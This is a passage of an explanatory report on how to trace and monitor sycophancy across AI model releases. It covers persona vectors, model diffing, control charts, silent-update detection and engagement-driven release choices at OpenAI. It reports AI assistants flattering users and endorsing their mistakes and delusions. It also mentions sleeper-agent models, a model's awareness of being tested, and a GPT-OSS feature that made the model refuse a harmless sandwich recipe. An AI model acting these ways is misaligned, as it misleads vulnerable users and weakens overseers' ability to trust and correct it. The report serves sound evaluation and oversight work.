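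Yang and colleagues also considered whether human preferences had shaped the fine-tuning data indirectly, through the assistants that wrote part of it. As a preliminary check, they scored a collection of human preferences, which ranked below both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. But that collection came from Reddit, and Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users reward a critical stance, so it is weak evidence about the ratings that shaped the assistants.

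A sycophancy vector can exist long before any preference-based training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted one from a base model trained on 210 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the 15 trillion used for the last checkpoint in the series. Adding it to a released OLMo 3 assistant raised sycophancy, as scored by a judge, by 16 points. Finding such a vector in a new version is therefore no evidence that an update created it. The evaluator has to measure whether the new version's activations have shifted along the vector.

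Several vectors can also affect the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made vectors for roles a model can play could rival a vector built specifically for sycophancy at changing that behaviour. An evaluator who monitored only the sycophancy vector might miss an update that worked through another.

### Comparing the insides of two versions

Persona vectors require the evaluator to name a trait in advance, whereas model diffing searches for any change in internal activity between two models.

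The simplest way to trace a behaviour to model internals is to subtract the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they added an amplified version of this difference to the fine-tuned model, it wrote text resembling its training data, even in answer to unrelated requests.

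The researchers then asked an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. The agent saw the activity differences and could ask both models up to five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences. The first agent also described the training in detail for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

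This would work very well for finding a bad batch of examples in such a narrow update, but updates are rarely that narrow. Minder and colleagues found that broad training, such as turning a base model into an assistant, left little or no readable trace. When they mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the narrow data. OpenAI's April 2025 update included several changes and was probably closer to the broad case, so finding no trace in such an update would not rule out a problem with its training data.

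A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a network that learns a single list of features to describe the activity of two models, so an evaluator can look for features that only one of them uses. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to released models with different designs in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their version reserves some features for each model in advance, because ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared ones.

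Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature in Qwen that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one in Llama that controlled claims of American superiority. Strengthening each feature had a clear effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they unexpectedly found a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

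These tests show that the features affect behaviour, but Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. When the researchers trained the crosscoder three times with different random seeds, the American feature appeared in only two of the runs.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o's April update before release. Their experiments give this only limited support. The update and its predecessor were versions of the same model, and the researchers' method had trouble in early tests on a similar pair, a base model and its fine-tuned version.

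Comparisons between closely related models can also mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found that standard crosscoders often labelled a concept as new in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B when the base model already had it. Training the crosscoders differently greatly reduced these errors. An evaluator who relied on such a label could mistake a long-standing tendency for a regression.

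A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability research, introduces stage-wise diffing to separate feature changes caused by new training data from those caused by changes in the model itself. Neither subtraction nor a crosscoder makes this distinction. Stage-wise diffing fine-tunes a dictionary of features in stages, on the old and new data and the old and new models, and tracks how each feature changes. The method isolated the relevant features in "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. It suits a developer investigating its own update, because it requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train each.

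### Who can run these tests

Outsiders can use most of these methods on open models and public data, but not on the main commercial assistants.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward audit | The reward model and answers for it to score | Public reward models |
| Preference-data audit | Pairs of answers and the raters' choices | Public datasets |
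| Persona vectors | The model's weights, and its training data if the aim is to screen it | Open models |
| Activation differences and crosscoders | The weights of both models | Pairs of open models |
| Stage-wise diffing | Two checkpoints and the data used to train each | Model families with published checkpoints and data, such as OLMo 3 |
| Controlled retraining | The data, training recipe and computing power | Mostly small models with published recipes |

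Developers have also begun to use these tools on commercial models. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training.

In the goblin case, users noticed the rise in goblin mentions without any special access. They could also have found the link to the Nerdy personality by sending ChatGPT the same prompts under each personality and counting the creatures mentioned. Only OpenAI could measure Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions, check which reward had favoured them or search GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. But OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins, so anyone could run the same tasks with and without that instruction and measure how much of GPT-5.5's habit it was hiding.

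## Monitoring behaviour over many releases

OpenAI could tell that its models' goblin habit was growing because it had figures for several consecutive versions. Comparing two versions measures a single change, but a longer series also shows whether that change was unusual, whether the behaviour had been building up, and whether it came back after a fix.

| Pattern | Cause to look for first | What else could produce it |
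|---|---|---|
| A step at one release | A fault in that update, or an incentive that it released | A new grader or test setting on the same date |
| A slow rise over many releases | Each version learning from the last one's weights or answers | A gradual change in users or topics |
| A steady unwanted level | Rewards, data or selection methods that every version shares | A grader that always flags the same share of harmless answers |
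| A return after each fix | A standing incentive that the fixes only hold back | Unrelated faults in separate updates |

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, invented the control chart in the 1920s to help manufacturers decide which changes in their output to investigate. The chart plots a measurement over time around a centre line, usually the mean, with control limits three standard deviations above and below it. *The I′-chart*, a paper on the use of these charts in healthcare, distinguishes common-cause variation, the "inherent fluctuations within a stable process", from special-cause variation, which signals that something has changed the process.

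Suppose a developer grades 1,000 conversations from each release, and on average 10% are sycophantic. The standard deviation of a rate p measured on n conversations is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 0.95 percentage points. The control limits are therefore about 7% and 13%.

A release at 16% is far outside the limits, so the developer should search that update for the cause. If the releases instead score 9%, 11%, 10% and 9%, there is no reason to search the one at 11%, because about half of all releases will be above average even if nothing has changed. A chart can show that the rate is stable at around 10%, but that rate may still be too high. To lower it, the developer has to change something that goes into every release, such as the reward signals, the fine-tuning data or the way it picks a version to ship.

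*Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, a study of control charts in hospitals, explains that control limits keep people from over-reacting to typical variation, especially when the latest or most extreme point catches their attention. If the measurements are normally distributed, about one point in 370 from a stable process still falls outside the limits, so a developer that tracks 20 behaviours over 18 releases (360 points) should expect about one false alarm.

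These limits account for chance in which conversations the developer grades, but not for variation between training runs. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the limits widen to about 3% and 17%, and the release at 16% falls within them. The developer might then search the update for a cause that doesn't exist. The developer can estimate the variation between runs by training the same recipe several times, or from how much earlier releases differed.

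A control chart can make a recurring problem look like several separate ones. Suppose the rate of harmful behaviour is 10% except at the fourth, ninth and fifteenth releases, when it jumps to 17% and falls again after a fix. The chart flags three special causes, and each investigation may find a different change to training. But if all three changes reduced the weight on accuracy, the developer would do better to remove the bias in the approval signal than to wait for a fourth surge.

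### A slow rise inside the limits

Suppose instead that the true rate rises by 0.4 points with each release, from 10% at the first to 12.8% at the eighth. Ignoring sampling noise, every release stays inside the limits. Comparing each version with the previous one won't reveal the rise either, because each difference is only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Chart users have extra rules for such cases. *Perspectives in Pediatric Ambulatory Anesthesia*, which describes one hospital's use of the charts, lists eight consecutive points on one side of the centre line and six consecutive points rising or falling. The second rule would seldom detect such a gradual climb, because noise of about 1 point would usually interrupt the run. In *Diagnostic Value of Run Chart Analysis*, Anhøj (2015) found little agreement on how long a run must be to count as unusual and called some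 of the other common tests questionable.

A trend test uses all eight results. Fitting a straight line to them gives a slope of 0.4 points per release, with a standard error of about 0.16. Chance alone would produce a slope this steep in about one series in 100. Comparing only the first and last releases gives much weaker evidence, a rise of 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.4.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can also detect small shifts that persist. For each release, the developer measures how far the result lies above the old mean, subtracts half a point to allow for noise, and adds the remainder to a running total that is never allowed to fall below zero. In this example, an alarm set at 5 points would go off at the seventh release, when the total would reach 5.5.

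All of these methods need a fixed baseline. If the developer recalculates the mean after every release, the centre line rises with the behaviour. By the eighth release it would be 11.4%, with an upper limit above 14%.

### Independent series

Outsiders can track behaviour across releases by giving the same test to every model they can still access. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested 38 models in short scenes where, for example, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 or begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. The tests that run through an API cost a median of three cents per model, so it is cheap to repeat them for every release.

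A second series shows how much such a trend can depend on wording. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The oldest GPT model agreed 4 points more often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?", while a recent one agreed 28 points less often. Claude models went from agreeing 7 points more often to 39 points less often. Developers seem to have steadily trained their models to resist leading questions.

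But when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", models of every generation resisted "right?", and release order no longer predicted how strongly they resisted. With the original wording, changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average, in old and new models alike. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh warns that if developers trained against requests of this kind, a fixed test would make the problem look fixed even though the models still gave in to a tentative user. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new phrasings for each release and keeping the design the same.

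*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) instead found a steady level of sycophancy across releases. The study sent 54 models from eight companies 60 opening messages, each from a user leaning one way on an economic or social decision. Every model offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024. However, the analysis pooled the companies, so opposite trends could have cancelled out. It also scored answers with no considerations either way, about a quarter of the total, as perfectly balanced, which would make real differences look smaller.

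Sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose in one generation and fell most of the way back in the next. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight models from three generations on 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. Without protective instructions, the average score on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for 2.5 and 2.01 for 3.0. The three Gemini 2.5 models were the worst of the eight at resisting demands for praise, so the cause was probably something they shared. But three generations are too few to tell whether 2.5 was unusual or Gemini's generations normally vary that much.

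Keough collected all the answers within about two months, which avoids the problem of comparing scores from different years. But the main grader was one of the Gemini 3.0 models under test, and the software could switch to another grader when it reached a usage limit. Keough found no sign in the scores that this had happened, but had not recorded which model graded each answer.

### Claude's answers to personal questions

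A fixed test cannot show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 9% of these sycophantic. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

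Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas), and Anthropic suggests this as one reason Claude was more sycophantic there. But if pushback has its usual effect, the extra six percentage points would raise the rate of sycophancy by only about half a point. More frequent pushback can't be the main reason unless pushback increases sycophancy far more in conversations about relationships than in others.

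The study gives live rates for only one period, so it does not show a trend. To compare versions, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation, with the earlier answers presented as the model's own, and had the model continue. On this test, Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate for relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not claim that its new training data caused the drop, because many other things changed between the two models.

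Testing models on conversations in which old models failed can also favour a new one. Suppose two versions are each sycophantic in 10% of situations, and their failures are independent. On a test of only the old version's failures, the old version would be sycophantic in 100% of cases and the new one in 10%. A fairer test would include failures by both versions, or use a random sample of conversations.

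Repeating the live measurement every month would create another problem, because the mix of topics would change. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations in Anthropic's study. If that share doubled and Claude behaved exactly as before, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11.2%. With 38,000 conversations, the control limits are only 0.4 points from the mean, so the chart would signal a large special cause. The usual correction is to calculate the rate for each topic, then average those rates using the same topic weights every month.

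### Rare conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports live measurements of conversations that involve serious distress and compares an October update of GPT-5 with the August version. The last two columns of the table show how much rarer unwanted answers became. I calculated the figures for the hard tests from the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's rules.

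| Subject | Users affected in a given week | Fall in live traffic | Fall on hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 94% |

The live and test results changed in the same direction but by different amounts. OpenAI had again picked hard conversations for its tests, and these may improve at a different rate from ordinary ones. The live figures may also reflect changes other than the new model. Around the same time, OpenAI began redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it attributes the fall in the suicide and self-harm figure to additional safeguards as well as the new model.

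Measurements of rare events depend heavily on the detector. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 1,090 messages. If the developer halves the rate of false alarms, the total falls to about 590, even with no change in users' health. If the assistant mishandles 18 of the 90 real cases and none of the false alarms, the share of flagged messages that get bad answers rises from 1.7% to 3.1%, although the model hasn't changed.

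For similar reasons, it isn't safe to combine the reductions OpenAI reports for successive releases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Combining that with the later fall of 65% would imply a drop of at least 74% from GPT-4o to the October model. Clinicians who compared those two models directly on hard conversations found a drop of 39%. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

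### Memory, long conversations and retired models

Memory can change an assistant's behaviour between updates. As a user's stored history grows, the model may become more agreeable towards that person with no change to its weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat this kind of personal context as a separate subject from preference data. An evaluator can isolate the effect of memory by sending the same prompts from a new account, from an old account, and from the old account with memory switched off.

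If people start having longer conversations, failures that develop late will become more common even if the model stays the same. The evaluator should therefore also compare answers at the same point in a conversation, such as the fifth or fiftieth turn. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations, which would allow such comparisons before release.

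A series of results also breaks when a company retires the model used as its baseline. To connect the old results with the new ones, an evaluator can run the old model and its replacement on the same test while both are available, and save the answers for later graders. Sometimes another company keeps the old model running. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. However, the same model can behave differently on another host if that host adds content filters or uses less precise arithmetic.

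### Detecting a silent change

To arrange results by release date, evaluators need to know when the releases happened. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one described in its safety report, and none of the seven with a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while replacing the model behind it across ten documented releases.

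Statistical tests can reveal a change that the company has not announced. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, for example from January and June, by counting how often two answers have the same token in the same position. Suppose two January answers match in 30% of positions on average, as do two June answers, but a January answer matches a June answer in only 20%. The test statistic is 30 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 20, whereas it would be about 0 if nothing had changed. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the evaluator shuffles the dates among the answers many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

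With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressing or watermarking the model, 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

Later methods are cheap enough to run continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model doesn't change, so the researchers flagged a change only when their statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, where users might expect the most stability. Two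 of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

Many services don't reveal probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore look for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can make a prompt that used to produce both tokens produce only one. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests that use only the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead scores a service's answers with a copy of the model the service claims to run. This method allows for legitimate differences in how companies run models, but it requires access to the claimed model.

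None of these tests shows whether an assistant has become more sycophantic. They can react to a single step of fine-tuning or to new hardware, and the probability method cannot distinguish the two. They are best used to prompt someone to run the full behavioural tests the same day. Changes in how a company runs its model can also affect users. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

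### Complaints as an alarm

User complaints often arrive before any test result, and they can be about behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Users noticed the goblins, the flattery in GPT-4o and the decline of Claude Code. The date of the first complaints also helps narrow down which update to examine.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of the behaviour. Suppose an assistant gives a million flattering answers a week and one recipient in 10,000 complains, producing 100 complaints. If a news story makes people five times as likely to complain, there will be 500 the next week even though the assistant hasn't changed. If an update instead doubles the number of flattering answers but makes the flattery subtle enough that each recipient is half as likely to complain, there will still be 100. People whose delusions an assistant endorses may be the least likely to report it.

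A developer can turn complaints into tests by running the prompts from them several times on both the current version and the previous one, along with a random sample of ordinary prompts. If both versions respond to the complaint prompts with flattery equally often, the latest update probably didn't cause it, even if the complaints are recent.

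## User return and growth as pressures on which version is released

Sycophancy could come partly from how a developer chooses which finished version to release, so examining every reward signal and training example could still miss a cause. That choice may depend on an engagement metric, such as the share of users who come back the next day.

### How engagement can affect behaviour

A developer can train on engagement by rewarding answers that keep people talking. It can also use engagement to choose between finished candidate models, or set a growth target that determines what its teams work on. A developer may do any one of these without the others.

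The clearest public example of engagement as a reward comes from Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot platform. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on labels generated automatically from users' behaviour, then used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30% for a chatbot with 6 billion parameters. The method did not change the chatbot's weights, though the researchers planned to fine-tune it later. Neither figure measures sycophancy, and people may have stayed because the chatbot had become more entertaining.

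OpenAI used a related signal to train GPT-4o. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the model learned from side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The comparisons record which answer users preferred, not whether they came back, so the method trains the model on approval. The published accounts do not describe OpenAI using return itself as a training reward.

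The best evidence that a company has used how often users return to choose between candidate versions also comes from OpenAI. HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, stood out partly because users came back to it more often. OpenAI has also set growth targets. Much less is public about how Anthropic, Google and xAI choose between candidates, so they may or may not do the same.

### Choosing between five candidates

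Suppose a developer finishes five candidates for an update and trained none of them on whether users return. In these invented figures, each extra point in either of the middle columns raises the share of users who return by 0.1 points.

| Candidate | Answers that endorse a user's mistake | Tasks solved | Users who return the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 62% | 40.0% |
| B | 10% | 64% | 40.4% |
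| C | 11% | 60% | 40.1% |
| D | 14% | 63% | 40.7% |
| E | 20% | 61% | 41.1% |

If the developer picks the candidate with the highest return rate, it releases E, the most sycophantic of the five and the second worst at solving tasks. This works like best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of answers. It favours anything that raises the return rate, including behaviour nobody intended to encourage.

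An ablation of E's training might correctly trace its sycophancy to a batch of chatty example conversations, and removing the batch would fix E. But this would not explain why the developer released E instead of B, and in the next update the developer could release another sycophantic candidate whose flattery has a different cause. After several releases, the developer might have a list of apparently unrelated faults, each with its own explanation in the training data.

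The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates vary and how strongly sycophancy correlates with user return. If the candidates' results are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for return. If the rate at which candidates endorse mistakes has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with return, the candidate with the highest return endorses mistakes about 2.3 percentage points more often than the average candidate. With 20 candidates, the difference is 3.7 points.

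The effect can also build up. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next five candidates, and those candidates vary as much as before, ten releases would add about 23 points. If the developer starts from the same model every time, the excess stays at 2.3 points.

A very large A/B test can even detect the effect of a rise in sycophancy that the developer's sycophancy test misses. With a million users on each version and a return rate of about 40%, the margin of error for the difference in return rates is 0.14 points. In the example, a 1.4-point rise in endorsement is enough to produce that difference. The 500-prompt sycophancy test had a margin of error of 2.5 points, even when the evaluator compared the versions prompt by prompt.

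To find out whether its choices favour sycophancy, a developer has to keep the candidates it rejects and run the same sycophancy test on them and the released versions. If sycophancy had no bearing on the choice, the most sycophantic of five candidates would be chosen one time in five on average. The probability of its being chosen in at least six of ten releases would be about 1 in 160. Such a result would show that the process favours sycophantic versions, but the cause might be a trait that often accompanies sycophancy, such as warmth. OpenAI has published no sycophancy scores for the candidates it rejected in favour of HH.

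### Return as OpenAI's yardstick

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track use of its products by the hour, day, week and month. He said this was "controversial at the time" because OpenAI had previously cared about whether its demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important metric.

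OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. But it also said that it tracked how regularly people came back, which it treated as evidence that they found ChatGPT useful.

A developer that maximised time spent, unlike one that maximised user return, would have a reason to draw out every conversation. However, a count of daily users does not distinguish a person who checks a recipe every evening from one who spends every evening seeking reassurance about a delusion. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gives to user return when it chooses a version.

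OpenAI's own research gives a reason to doubt that people who use ChatGPT often always benefit from it. OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but it does show that a high return rate can include many people who are doing badly.

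### Growth targets after GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo listed goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

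With a goal of that size, small differences between candidates matter. In the invented example, releasing E instead of B raises the number of users who return the next day by 1.7%, about a third of the way to a 5% increase. Turley's complaint was about how the safer model connected with users, so its personality was an obvious thing to change. But the memo, as reported, contained no request to make ChatGPT more flattering, and teams could also have pursued the goal through faster answers or better search.

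Altman followed with a "code red" memo in December. Virginia Business reported that it delayed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that the company could concentrate on ChatGPT. The memo also called for "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean that OpenAI would seek more engagement even if this made ChatGPT more sycophantic. That goes further than the quoted words, since user signals can also reveal wrong or unhelpful answers. But the Journal linked the phrase to the kind of signals that had trained GPT-4o. It reported that early versions trained heavily on them had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so greater ability in those subjects does not explain most of their popularity.

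Growth remained a concern in 2026. OpenAI aimed for a billion users by the end of 2025 but reached 900 million in February and a billion only at the end of July, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Ben's Bites' *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company also missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year.

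### The protests over GPT-4o's retirement

When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users in August 2025, Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, which *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates to be about 100,000 people.

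Those users protested. During a live podcast with Altman, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some people tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They complained that GPT-5.2, the newest model, was colder and had more guardrails against the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

The protests show that some people will go to great lengths to keep an agreeable model, but 100,000 users are weak evidence of what makes hundreds of millions return. The 0.1% may understate GPT-4o's appeal, because people on the free version could not select it. But it may also include people who used GPT-4o only because they never changed their settings.

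OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests from its most attached users. But it took their feedback into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These changes show that demand for GPT-4o's manner affected later versions, though warmth does not necessarily bring sycophancy.

### Advertising, former staff and lawsuits

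OpenAI had not sold advertising in ChatGPT when it released HH, so advertising cannot explain that version's flattery, but it could strengthen the incentive in later ones. A subscriber pays the same for ten conversations as for fifty, whereas every extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. OpenAI began an advertising pilot in early 2026 and announced in May that it would expand to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements will not change ChatGPT's answers. Even if it keeps that promise, advertising revenue could influence which version it releases.

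OpenAI has also promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". According to a commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), this promise will be hard to keep and hard to measure because small gains in engagement can be worth so much. Its example, Meta's second quarter of 2025, overstates what extra engagement alone is worth. Meta reported 8% more engagement and 22% more advertising revenue, but revenue would have risen by only 8% if it had kept pace with engagement. The rest came from earning about 13% more per unit of engagement, perhaps through better targeting or higher prices.

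Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over its plans for advertising. In her essay, quoted in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she wrote that, according to press reports, OpenAI was already trying to increase its number of daily users, probably by making the model "more flattering and sycophantic". Because she relied on the press for this claim, her essay does not independently confirm it. The Decoder summarised her argument less cautiously, as though OpenAI were already optimising for engagement and making ChatGPT more flattering despite internal warnings.

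Lawsuits make the same accusation more forcefully. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed after the suicide of Carrier's daughter, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to hold sycophantic conversations to keep users "hooked and engaged". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory drew people "further and further into engagement" and that Altman personally chose which features to launch. Florida pleads these allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

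In October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. The states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). This reasoning is weak on its own, because a model can become sycophantic through its fine-tuning data or an unintended bias in its reward. The eight complaints also share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight separate investigations. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

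The lawsuits could eventually produce better evidence than they contain now. To prove that OpenAI chose flattery to increase engagement, the states would need documents showing what the company knew about each candidate when it chose which one to release. The obvious records to seek first would be HH's A/B results and the Model Behavior team's discussion of HH's sycophancy.

### The companies' reply

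OpenAI's main defence is that people return to things they find useful. This is plausible, and the example with five candidates allows for it, since solving more tasks raises return as much as endorsing more mistakes does. A developer that ignored return would lose information about which version helps people. But a developer cannot tell from return alone whether a version solves more tasks or flatters more. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to an assistant that endorsed what they had done.

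Flattery can also drive users away, as the reaction to HH showed. A flattering version might win a week-long test but lose a six-month one, once users tire of its praise or its bad advice has consequences. A company that measured return over six months would then have a commercial reason to avoid flattery. OpenAI appears to accept part of this argument. It blamed the April update partly on its own focus on short-term feedback, and in August it said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. But a longer test won't remove the incentive to flatter if the users who become most dependent also stay longest.

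GPT-5 is the strongest evidence in the companies' favour. OpenAI had the same need for growth, yet it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and its own tests showed a large drop in sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report two outside evaluations that also found improvements. The children's safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Researchers at MIT found it much better in simulated crises, but it still had trouble responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The weakness with addiction is worth monitoring because dependence can bring users back more often, but nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI left it there deliberately.

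A developer can therefore limit the effect of a commercial incentive without removing the incentive. If the developer in the example first rejects every candidate that endorses more than 12% of mistakes, only A, B and C remain, and it releases B. Releasing B instead of E cuts the rate of endorsement from 20% to 10%, but lowers return by 0.7 points. The developer could recover those points by relaxing the limit. Selecting for return can also still favour sycophancy among the candidates that pass, and the limit doesn't protect users from kinds of sycophancy that the test misses.

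Code Orange is consistent with this reading. Two months after OpenAI released a less sycophantic model, its head of ChatGPT told staff that the model was not connecting with users and that the company needed more users. A low sycophancy score for GPT-5 is good evidence that the company's countermeasures worked in that version, but it is no evidence that the pressure on the next release decision has weakened. To judge that, an evaluator would need to know the rules for releasing a version, who can override them, and how often someone has.

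### What attorneys general have demanded

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to address this pressure, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published, went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Chai, and asked them to commit to 16 demands by 16 January 2026.

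The sixth demand was to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". The seventh was to name executives responsible for sycophantic and delusional outputs, and to tie employees' and leaders' performance measures to safety instead of only to user growth or revenue. The attorneys general also wanted companies to:

- Test models for harmful sycophancy before release and publish the results.
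- Withdraw a product if they could not stop dangerous sycophantic outputs.
- Let outside researchers evaluate models before release and publish without the company's approval.
- Disclose the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations that followed an incident.
- Train the people who rate answers about the company's policies on sycophancy.

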